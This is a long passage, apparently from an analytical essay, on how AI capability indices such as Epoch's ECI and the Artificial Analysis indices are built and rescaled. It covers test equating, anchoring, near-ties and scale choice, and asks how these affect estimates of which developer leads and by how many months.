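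The weights changed too. GDPval-AA joined the index in January, was its heaviest benchmark in June at 20%, fell to 10% in September and had been removed by the end of October. Benchmarks that Artificial Analysis carried over unchanged from version 4.3 make up only 35% of the weight in version 5.0, and none of version 3.0's ten benchmarks remains in its original form.

Saturation explains only part of this turnover. In mid-2026, datamager forecast when the leading models would pass 90% on each test. They had already done so on GPQA Diamond and were expected to on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by about October, so the removal of both tests in September roughly matched the forecast. But datamager didn't expect models to pass 90% on τ³-Banking or SciCode until after 2028, and Artificial Analysis dropped both in 2026. It dropped τ³-Banking because it wanted a broader range of office work and a test set that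 developers couldn't see. Tests with private questions or answers made up about 20% of the index's weight in version 4.1 and 60% in version 5.0.

When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2 of its index, it wrote that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through major model launches, but was now updating it because the best models were improving so fast. Version 4.2 was the first of three revisions in under eight weeks.

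### How examiners equate tests

Exam boards face the same problem every year, since they can't reuse a test that last year's students have seen. They solve it by *equating*, which means working out what score on one version of a test corresponds to a given score on another. The two versions must share either questions or test-takers.

Suppose two years' exams share 20 questions, and students average 12 right on those questions in both years. The two groups are then about equally able. If the average on the full exam fell from 55 marks to 50, the new exam was about five marks harder, and the examiners can add five marks to every score on it. If the second group had averaged 14 on the shared questions, it would have been stronger than the first, and the new exam would have been more than five marks harder. An item response model keeps the difficulties and slopes already estimated for the shared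 questions, which puts the new questions on the old scale.

In the other design, one group of students takes both exams. If the students haven't changed between sittings, any difference in their average score comes from the exams. That is hard to guarantee with people, because they get tired, remember questions and learn things in the meantime.

With AI, the first design works less well and the second works better. A shared benchmark can leak into the training data of newer models. Suppose a new model should score 50% on an old benchmark with a slope of 0.1, but scores 65% because its training data included some of the answers. Its capability then looks 6.2 points higher than it is. If all the new models have this advantage, the fit will also overestimate the difficulty of the new benchmarks they take, because the models score lower on them than their apparent capability predicts. If only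 one developer's models have it, that developer's lead changes. This is consistent with Zhu's finding that contaminated benchmarks disturb the spacing of models much more than their order.

AI models improve so quickly that an old benchmark soon provides almost no information about new models, even if its questions stay secret. In school exams, a shared question stays useful from one year to the next because each year's school-leavers are about as able as the last.

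An old model doesn't learn between tests. If its parameters haven't changed and it scores 60% on one test and 35% on another, the difference comes from the tests and how people ran them. This makes models natural anchors, and Artificial Analysis already uses them for some of its component ratings. In June it set human experts at 1000 on GDPval-AA, and it later fixed that scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, a rating of 1600.

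However, a frozen model may gain or lose points because its tools have changed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 came with different agent software from version 2.1, and models can run code in CritPt v2. Old models can also become unavailable. Artificial Analysis twice had to replace a grader model because its developer had withdrawn it, and Claude Fable 5 was unavailable when it led the index in June. Open-weight models are less likely to be lost, since anyone can keep a copy.

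One anchor model can also link only a limited range of tests. A model from 2023 would probably score close to zero on Terminal-Bench-Science, so its score would be of very little use in estimating how hard that benchmark is. Scales that cover many years therefore depend on a chain of models, with those from each period linking the tests just before them to the tests just after.

### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

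Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index v1 together with version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index. This made breaks in the Intelligence Index's scale less of a problem, because that index no longer had to both rank current models and record progress.

The company describes the Progress Index as an item response estimate of general capability across its own evaluations, so a model that scores 15% on a very hard new test doesn't lose points for taking it. If a model has several effort settings, the charts show the highest-scoring one. The Progress Index scale doesn't stop at 100, unlike the Intelligence Index scale, so the scores Raschka compared could be above 300.

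Artificial Analysis is well placed to build such a chain. It runs its own tests, and successive versions of the Intelligence Index usually share many benchmarks. For example, version 4.0 kept seven of version 3.0's ten. The company also kept running IFBench on new models after removing it from the index, and it still lists most of its retired tests on its evaluations page, under the label "Legacy". Results like these could connect a model from 2024 to one from late 2026 through the models in between.

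In its short description of the index, the company promises a scale that stays consistent over time. It doesn't specify which tests, current or retired, enter the estimate, which models or benchmarks fix the zero and the unit, or what happens to old scores when it adds a test. These choices affect how far a reader can rely on the scale's consistency. When adding a test, the company could estimate everything again, which would let old scores move, or hold the old values fixed and estimate only the new ones. Both methods produce a continuous scale. Anyone who saves today's scores can find out which method the company uses by checking them again after the next test is added.

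The company uses the Progress Index to chart progress and to track the price of a given level of capability. Tracking prices would make little sense on the Intelligence Index, where a score of 50 was the highest in the world in January but eight points below the leader's in October.

### Refitting everything at Epoch

Epoch AI estimates everything again. Each update of the Epoch Capabilities Index uses all the results, old and new, and produces new estimates for every model and benchmark. Epoch AI then converts each model's raw capability C to the published scale:

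ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The two anchors therefore keep their scores in every update. The raw scale is less stable because its zero is the average difficulty of the benchmarks. If Epoch adds a benchmark that is 4.2 raw units harder than the average of the existing 41, the average rises by 0.1 and every model's raw capability drops by 0.1. The drop cancels in the formula, which uses only differences between models.

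New information about the models that fix the scale can change other models' scores. On the scale of the 2025 paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. A third model at 3.07 would have an ECI of 160. If new results then raised the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.70 and changed nothing else, the third model would drop to 158.3, although nobody had retested it. GPT-5 would stay at 150 because the scale fixes it there, so its higher estimate would show up only as a lower score for the third model.

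The anchors' lack of error bars is misleading in the same way, since Epoch hasn't measured GPT-5 perfectly. Any uncertainty about the two anchors is included in the intervals of all the other models, and it tends to grow with distance from the anchors. It usually affects a model's lead over another less than it affects a model's score. In the example above, an 8-point gap between two other models would shrink by less than half a point.

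Globaia, whose dashboard now uses the ECI, warns that earlier scores can shift by a few points between updates. This makes scores harder to quote, since each is accurate only for a particular date. But the revisions also let later evidence correct early mistakes, such as overestimating a new benchmark's difficulty.

#### Changing the anchor

Ho and colleagues anchored their original scale on a benchmark, WinoGrande, instead of on two models. Choosing a different benchmark should in principle change only the scale's zero point and unit.

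The penalty on large values complicates this a little. If the anchor were twice as steep as WinoGrande, all the capability values would double, and the penalty on each would quadruple. If it were much harder, many capabilities would become negative, and the penalty would pull them up instead of down. With a mild penalty, these effects should be small for models with many scores and larger for models with only a few. Epoch's current method avoids the problem by applying the anchors after the fit, so they can't influence the raw estimates.

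Epoch AI says it may revisit its two anchor models as it adds newer models and benchmarks. Changing them would renumber the whole index, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit renumbers a weather record. The change could eventually be justified, because as the leading models move further beyond GPT-5, the size of a point will depend on the distance between two old models that fewer and fewer new benchmarks include.

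### Freezing past scores

datamager's index takes the opposite approach to Epoch's. Once a model has a score, it keeps that score permanently, and the old models' scores are used to calibrate new benchmarks.

Suppose two old models have capabilities frozen at 140 and 150, and they score 10% and 25% on a new benchmark. Their odds of success are 1 to 9 and 1 to 3, so ten points of capability triple the odds. A new model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so it must be at 160, and one that scores 75% must be at 170.

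The actual index puts OpenAI's o1, as released in December 2024, at 1200. On that scale, GPT-4 Turbo is at 530, GPT-5 at 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1900. datamager used Internet Archive copies of old leaderboards to replay four versions of the Intelligence Index, adding the tests in the order Artificial Analysis introduced them.

The rules don't allow old scores to change when tests are added, so the fact that they stayed the same in this replay isn't evidence that the method works. A better check was to measure the old models again using only the new set of tests, and their scores stayed within 1% of the old ones. The same version change had moved Artificial Analysis' published scores by about 30% on average.

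A one percent error doesn't mean much on a scale with an arbitrary zero, because adding 10,000 to every score would make the percentage far smaller without improving anything. Comparing the error with the gap between two models is more useful. One percent of 1900 is 19 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 54 points ahead of Kimi K3, the best open-weight model at the time. An error of that size would matter when two models have close scores, but hardly at all for the 1,370-point rise since GPT-4 Turbo.

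The method gives up the chance to correct mistakes. Suppose the second old model in the example had scored 30% by chance instead of 25%. The benchmark would look steeper, and the new model with 75% would get a score of 164 instead of 170. Epoch could fix this when more results came in. In a frozen index, the 164 would stay and then be used to calibrate the next benchmark. Using many models and tests makes each error smaller, but the errors still accumulate from one revision to the next. If they are independent, the typical error after four revisions is twice as large as after one.

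The index is also one person's project, and datamager had not released the code when describing it. Still, it shows that Artificial Analysis's published results were enough to build a continuous scale months before the company launched its own.

### Separate tests for each era

In an August 2026 comparison of open and closed models, SemiAnalysis calls it a mistake to measure all historical models with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era. It compares the two groups era by era instead.

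This objection applies most directly to a fixed set of tests, which none of the long scales uses, but it also points to a weakness they share. Equating works when both versions of an exam test the same thing. Nobody can equate a maths exam with a history exam, even if the same students take both, although one score can be used to predict the other. The Intelligence Index went from multiple-choice questions and competition maths to weeks-long business projects in little more than a year. An item response model will put all of these on one line because it assumes that there is only one. Benchmarks in different subjects rank models in similar ways, which makes the assumption more plausible, but similar rankings today don't prove that a point of capability meant the same thing in 2023.

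SemiAnalysis gives an example of why this could matter. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, drew wide attention in January 2025, yet SemiAnalysis says nobody used it for economically valuable work. It considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. The claim about R1 is surely too sweeping, but if it is even roughly right, being close to the leader in 2025 was worth much less commercially than being equally close in 2026.

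Using separate tests for each era keeps scores in the range where benchmarks distinguish models well, and it stops errors from passing from one era to the next. But leads from different eras can't be compared in points. If open-weight models were 15 points behind on the 2024 tests and 10 points behind on the 2026 tests, the gap might have narrowed, or the newer tests might spread models' scores out less.

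Measuring the lag in days avoids the difference in units, but the follower has to reach the leader's old level while the same tests are still in use, or someone has to run the old tests on it later. Open-weight models are about four months behind on average, so measuring their lag without rerunning old tests requires each set of tests to stay in use considerably longer than that.

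## From model scores to a lead between developers

Capability indices score models, but people who ask who is ahead usually mean a company or a group of companies. To compare these, an analyst has to choose a model to represent each developer, decide when that model arrived, and measure the lead in points or in time.

### The best model to date

The usual choice is the best model that a developer has released so far. Its score on day t is the developer's *frontier*:

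F(t) = the highest score among the models the developer had released by day t

A developer's frontier, F, never falls, and it rises only when the developer releases a model that scores higher than all its earlier ones. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GPT-5.1 scores 149.7, slightly below the older GPT-5 at 150, so the release of GPT-5.1 didn't change OpenAI's frontier.

Scoring each developer by its best model favors developers who release many models, just as keeping a model's best score across settings favors models tested in several settings. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, calls this bias a winner's curse and notes that it could favor proprietary models, since testers usually run more of them.

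The same calculation works for a group of developers, such as all those with open-weight models. But one company can have both open-weight and proprietary models. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on August 5, 2025, and the proprietary GPT-5 two days later. Epoch scores them at 140.8 and 150, a gap of about nine points. The lead of proprietary models therefore depends partly on which models companies choose to release with open weights.

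The lag of open-weight models also differs from China's lag behind the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, about twice its estimate for open-weight models over most of that period. One likely reason is that the best open-weight model was sometimes American, as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was in 2024.

### What counts as released

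A model can have several release dates. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but developers could not pay to use it until April 16, 2025. A rival that matched o3 on June 1, 2025 would have been 163 days behind measured from the announcement, but 46 days behind measured from the start of paid access. The 117-day difference is about as long as the average lag that Epoch reports for open-weight models in 2026.

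The announcement date is closer to when the developer had the capability. The access date is when outsiders could test the model and use it for work, so it is better for comparing products. Open-weight models have a third date, when the weights become available for download. Raschka counts from that date, which makes sense for anyone who wants to run the model themselves. But it makes Moonshot look about a week slower, because Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the rankings before its weights came out.

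Developers also update models without changing their names. In its October 2025 data, Epoch AI listed a June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro under the original model's publication date, March 25. Anyone who used that date would have credited Google with the June version's score 72 days early. In the 2026 data, the June version has its own entry and date.

Unreleased models don't appear in any of these calculations. For example, Epoch lists an AI co-mathematician from Google DeepMind as unreleased, with no ECI score. Epoch warns that leading proprietary developers don't always release their most capable models, so its estimates may understate their lead over open-weight developers. Between two proprietary developers, the estimated lead could be too large or too small, because either could be holding back the better model.

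### Measuring the distance in points or in days

Once each side has a frontier, the two measures are simple to define:

points gap on day t = F_leader(t) − F_follower(t)

catch-up lag on day t = t − T, where T is the day the leader first reached the follower's current score

The points gap changes only when one side releases a better model, but the lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases one. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo went from 175 days behind to 177 in the two days after its release.

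The lag is the age of the leader's first model to reach the follower's current level. It grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, so quoting only launch-day figures makes followers look closer than they usually are. If an open-weight developer releases a better model every 120 days, and each is 64 days behind at launch, its lag climbs from 64 to 184 days between releases and averages 124.

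Raschka's other launch-day figures are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. They are useful for comparing releases, but measuring how far behind a developer is today requires the current lag.

A release by the leader can widen the gap in points while barely changing the lag in time. On April 20, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI and the best proprietary model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, a gap of 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. The lag grew only by the three days that had passed, because the new model didn't change the date when a proprietary model first reached Kimi's score.

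The catch-up lag measures how long the follower took to reach a level the leader had already reached. It doesn't predict how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives an example from June, when the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the Intelligence Index score of GPT-5.4, a model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already scored nine points higher, and nobody could yet know how long open-weight models would take to match it.

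### Epoch's estimates for open-weight models

Epoch AI's first study covers January 2023 to October 2025. For each ECI score that both proprietary and open-weight models had reached, Epoch measured the time between the two frontiers reaching it, and averaged the results. The average gap was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, though Epoch's summary gives it as around three months. The average gap in ECI scores was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

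The gap sometimes closed completely, which an average does not show. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B as level with the best proprietary model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later. Llama scored two points lower, but Epoch treats two models as level if the difference is not statistically significant. Under the same rule, Epoch counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126.

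The 2026 update covers January 1 to May 28 and works day by day. For each day, Epoch AI follows these steps:

1. It finds the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. It compares that model with each proprietary model that has held the top score. To allow for uncertainty, it resamples the benchmark results many times, refits the index each time, and counts how often the open-weight model comes out ahead.
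3. If the open-weight model is ahead in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up with that proprietary model.
4. It finds the most recent date on which the best proprietary model was one that the open-weight model had caught up with. The lag is the number of days since then.

The lag averaged four months over the period. The gap in scores, which needs no such test, averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

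The 5% rule favors followers, since a model that is probably slightly worse still counts as having caught up. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

#### Why near-ties matter so much

That change is large because the frontier rises in steps. Z.AI's GLM-5.1, released on April 7, 2026, has an ECI score of 149.94, and GPT-5 has 150.00. Under the strict rule, GLM-5.1 hadn't caught up with GPT-5, so its lag was measured from GPT-5's release, 243 days earlier. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.1 points higher, its lag would have been measured from the release of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the next big step up, and would have been 140 days. That 0.1-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

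Epoch's two averaging methods also handle near-ties differently. Suppose the leader releases a model every 100 days, each ten points better than the last, and the follower releases a copy of each one 90 days later.

| How the lag is averaged | Follower's scores exactly match | Follower's scores are 0.1 lower, under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Across score levels, as in 2025 | 90 days | about 91 days |
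| Across days, as in 2026 | about 40 days, if a tie counts as catching up | about 140 days |

If the follower's models exactly match the leader's scores, the follower is level with the leader for the first ten days after each of its own releases. Its lag then grows from zero to 90 days by the time of its next release, so the average lag is about 40 days. If each of the follower's scores is 0.1 points lower, it never catches up with the model it copied, and its lag runs from 90 to 190 days. Averaging across score levels avoids this swing because the 0.1-point difference is only 1% of each ten-point step.

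Epoch describes the gap as slightly larger in the 2026 study than in the earlier one. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the studies average differently and four months is well inside the first study's interval. The gaps of 7 and 8 points are also too close to show a change.

### Comparing two companies

The same data can be used to compare individual companies. The table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's best ECI scores on five days in 2026. Anthropic's lag runs from the day OpenAI first equaled or beat Anthropic's score.

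| Day | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best | Points gap | Anthropic's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.19 | Claude Opus 4.5, 149.89 | 4.30 | 181 days |
| February 5 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.89 | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.28 | 0.61 | 0 days |
| April 15 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.73 | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.28 | 2.45 | 69 days |
| April 16 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.73 | Claude Opus 4.7, 156.18 | 1.55 | 42 days |
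| April 23 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.35 | Claude Opus 4.7, 156.18 | 3.17 | 49 days |

On February 5 both companies released a new model, and Anthropic's lag fell from half a year to zero. Neither figure describes the race that winter well. An average over several months or a chart of both frontiers would be better.

The lead also depends on which models are eligible. Someone who excluded OpenAI's Pro versions, perhaps because they are too expensive for ordinary use, would compare Claude Opus 4.7 with the standard GPT-5.4, which scored 156.13. Anthropic would then have led by 0.05 points from April 16 until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later.

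Small gaps between individual companies are hard to distinguish from noise. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro are 1.55 points apart, but their 90% intervals overlap, running from 153.1 to 164.1 and from 155.1 to 165.4 respectively. Some of the error is common to both models and cancels in the comparison, but probably not enough to make the gap convincing.

#### Dividing the gap by the speed of progress

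In 2025, Ho and colleagues used a third method, which divides the gap in scores by the frontier's yearly rise. Their ten best models, which came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, were within about 0.2 units of one another on the paper's original scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), so a gap of 0.2 units equals 0.2/0.55 years of progress, or a little over four months. They concluded that the labs were easily within a year of each other, and more likely within a few months.

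This method uses the average rate of progress over a long period, so a near-tie can't shift the result by a whole step in the frontier. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier rose by 9.35 points in 259 days, or about 13 points a year. At that rate, the 8-point gap between proprietary and open-weight models in the 2026 data corresponds to a lag of about seven months, compared with four under Epoch's own rule and six under the strict one. Most of the difference between four months and seven comes from how each method counts a follower that has almost caught up.

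Dividing by an average speed has its own weakness. It assumes that a point is the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

### Is a point worth the same everywhere?

Epoch AI claims that its ECI scale is linear, but notes that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. Its example is METR's time horizon, a task length that doubled with roughly every 5 ECI points when the index launched.

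That relationship alone can reverse a conclusion about a lead. Suppose the leader scores 130 and the follower 120, and some years later they score 160 and 152. Suppose also that a score of 120 corresponds to three-minute tasks.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 130 | 160 |
| Follower's score | 120 | 152 |
| Points gap | 10 | 8 |
| Leader's task length | 12 minutes | 12.8 hours |
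| Follower's task length | 3 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| Difference in task length | 9 minutes | 8.6 hours |
| Ratio of task lengths | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The lead has shrunk from 10 points to 8, while the difference in task length has grown 57-fold. The ratio of task lengths has also shrunk, because each point on the index multiplies task length by the same factor.

The exact growth depends on the doubling rate. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models with known time horizons and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. On the ECI scale, their formula implies that task length doubles about every 4.5 points, so task length in the example would grow more than 90-fold.

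Hours aren't obviously the better unit, however. METR's estimates are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if capability rose in proportion to task length, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

#### Where the equal steps come from

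According to the same essay, the ECI's equal steps come from the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same basic shape. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve of any shape, the same scores would determine only the order of the models.

The essay treats the choice of curve as fairly minor for the broad history of AI, because ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple ranks. A different curve would mainly change small details, such as the size of the step between two versions of a model. But a lead of a few points between developers is also a small detail, so this argument doesn't help much when comparing them.

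Educational testers have faced the same problem. Lord (1975), in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, examined six sets of test results and found that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes. He called this an unpleasant situation and showed that a suitable transformation of the ability scale removes the pattern. If slopes are steeper at the top, for example, stretching that part of the scale makes them shallower. The transformation doesn't change the predicted chance of a right answer for any student or question, so no one can tell from the results which scale is correct.

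Something similar may apply to the ECI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* reports that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, on average. Stretching the upper part of the scale by half would even out the slopes. The later gap in the example, from 152 to 160, would then be 12 points, so the lead would have grown from 10 points to 12 instead of shrinking to 8. The essay gives no firm explanation for the difference in slopes, since newer benchmarks may simply be better at separating models, but the stretched scale would fit the scores equally well.

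#### A gap between schoolchildren

*The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (Bond and Lang, 2012) shows with real data how much the choice of scale can matter. In one American survey, Black children scored 0.25 standard deviations below white children in reading in kindergarten and 0.61 below by third grade. How much the gap appeared to widen at school depended on the scale. When Bond and Lang tried other scales that kept all the scores in the same order, the gap did not grow over these years on some scales and grew twice as much on others.

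They explain the reason with an imaginary test of three skills that children always learn in the same order. Each group has 20 children, of whom two have no skills and two have all three. Of the other 16 Black children, 14 have one skill and two have two. Of the other 16 white children, two have one skill and 14 have two. If each child's score is the number of skills they have, the gap between the groups is 0.73 standard deviations. If the second skill is worth almost nothing, the gap disappears, and if it is the only one that matters much, the gap is 1.20. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much each skill is worth, which the test can't measure even though it shows which skills each child has.

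Bond and Lang see three possible responses: draw only the conclusions that hold on every scale, assume a shape for the distribution of ability, or tie the scores to an outcome that people care about. They later took the third approach by tying test scores to adult outcomes. Converting ECI points into task length is similar, as would be converting them into revenue or wages. Each conversion expresses the gap in a meaningful unit, but whether the gap appears to be growing can depend on the outcome chosen.

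### What stays the same on any scale

The first response still leaves some usable measures for comparing AI developers. One is the catch-up lag, which doesn't depend on the size of a point on the scale.

Replacing every score s with g(s), where g can stretch or squeeze the scale but keeps higher scores higher, does not change the lag between developers. Each developer's best model is still its best model, and the leader's score is at least as high as the follower's on the new scale exactly when it was on the old one. The leader therefore first reached the follower's level on the same day. In the example above, if the leader had first reached 152 on March 1 and the follower on July 1, the follower would be four months behind. Measured in task length, they would have reached 4.2 hours on those same dates, so the lag would still be four months.

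*How far behind are open models?* measured how long after a proprietary model each open-weight model first passed set scores on individual benchmarks. On several of them, it matched DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1-preview, a lag of 4.3 months, or 130 days. Raschka's launch-day lag for R1 on the Progress Index is also 130 days. The two methods use scores in different units, but they give the same lag if they match R1 with the same earlier model.

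Epoch's 5% rule also doesn't depend on the scale, since it uses only which model is ahead in each sample. Averaging lags across days keeps this independence, but averaging them across score levels, as Epoch did in 2025, does not, because stretching the top of the scale would give more weight to the lags at high scores. Epoch's newer method is therefore less affected by a change of scale, although the older one is less sensitive to near-ties.

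Some conclusions about gaps in points also hold however large a point may be at each level of the scale. If the leader improves while the follower stands still, as happened when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the gap has grown. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores between Claude Fable 5.2 and Amazon's Ergo, so it is closer to the leader than Ergo is. Kimi is 31 points from the leader and 14 from Ergo, but it isn't safe to conclude that the first gap is larger. The two gaps cover different parts of the scale, and stretching the lower part enough would reverse their order. The gap from 120 to 130 and the later one from 152 to 160 can't be safely compared for the same reason.

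### What a lag still depends on

A lag depends heavily on how the index orders the models, and so on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimize more aggressively for public ones. If so, open-weight models pass old proprietary models on a public index sooner than they should, and rescaling the scores would not correct that. The lag also depends on the release dates, the treatment of near-ties and which models have scores. In October 2025, for example, Epoch thought its estimate of the current gap was probably too large because newer open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b, didn't yet have enough results for an ECI score.

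A developer's lead in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their data and found that the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterward. A follower that stayed 0.2 units behind throughout would have been about seven months behind at the earlier speed and three and a half months behind at the later one.

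## Whether one number is enough

Measuring a developer's lead, in points or in days, means putting all models in a single order from least to most capable. Epoch's formula guarantees such an order by giving each model only one capability. Whether that is reasonable depends on three premises:

1. Benchmark results rise and fall together, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others.
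2. One factor explains most of this shared movement.
3. That factor is what people mean by capability when they ask who is ahead.

### Results that rise and fall together

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average rank correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, somewhat higher than the median of 0.73 in Epoch's data. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. Four of the twelve imitate paid work, and their results correlated with those of the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another.

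High correlations between benchmarks can mislead when the models differ greatly in age. Suppose two benchmarks test unrelated skills. Old models average 30% on both, and new models average 70% on both. Within each generation, scores vary by about 5 points around the average, and scores on the two benchmarks are uncorrelated. With equal numbers of old and new models, the correlation across all of them is still 0.94.

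Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. Its results for METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Its results for Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, cover only models released since December 2024, so their rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks.

### How much one factor explains

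The usual tool for the second premise is *principal component analysis*. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

In Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 models, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was close to a general average, the second emphasized maths and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. A large first component also appears in newer analyses, including Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability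 + Claudiness* for Epoch AI, which uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77, before chat training | Knowledge, common sense, maths, coding and others | Nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
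| Zhu | 96, counting effort settings separately | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

According to Krakauer, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in human intelligence tests. Most of the AI figures are higher, but they aren't independent of the correlations above, because a large first component is mostly another way of expressing a high average correlation. If each pair of k benchmarks has a correlation of r, the first component explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. For twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79, that is 81%, close to Zhu's 79%. Pooling old and new models inflates both the average correlation and the first component's share.

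#### How well one capability predicts scores

The item response fit offers a more direct test, because it predicts every model's score on every benchmark from a single capability value per model. Ho and colleagues compared these predictions with the real scores using R², the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the predictions explain. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The fit used these same scores, so its predictions of new scores would probably be somewhat worse.

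The comparison with METR's time horizons is a harder test, because those measurements were not used in the fit. Estimated capability predicted the time horizons with an R² of 0.85, against a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that overlapped enough with METR's data. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative values, meaning that their predictions were worse than using the average time horizon for every model.

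Combining benchmarks evidently removes a lot of the noise in individual ones. But time horizons have grown steadily, so any measure that rises with release date should predict them fairly well. The 0.85 is therefore good evidence that the index tracks long-run progress, but much weaker evidence that it can distinguish two rival models released in the same month.

### Where the common factor comes from

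Benchmark results can share a large common factor even if no single ability produces it. Epoch AI's Burnham describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each require their own work, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

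Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for over a century. Krakauer separates the statistical fact that test results correlate from the claim that a single mental capacity causes the correlation. The results could also correlate without a single cause, for instance if different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities.

Language models' abilities overlap for several obvious reasons. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). If all developers use more compute, every ability that benefits from it improves at the same time. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes that one dimension dominates because models share the same initial training, predicting internet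 text. Developers also buy or build training material for many of the same tasks.

In the deep world, a developer ahead on the index should also be ahead on tasks that nobody has tested, while in the contingent world its lead may not extend beyond the kinds of tasks that developers have worked on. Burnham suggests checking whether results on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

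#### Removing the effect of release date

A partial remedy for pooling is to subtract the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, then repeat the analysis on what is left. In Krakauer's data, this lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's analysis, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are also consistent with no drop.

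A general factor therefore remains after the adjustment, which supports using a single index. But flagship models and small, cheap ones often come out in the same month, and the flagships are better at nearly everything. A comparison of leading developers involves only the flagships, which differ much less from one another.

Krakauer also analyzed each period separately, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. The drop is consistent with developers beginning to specialize, but four models are far too few to establish it.

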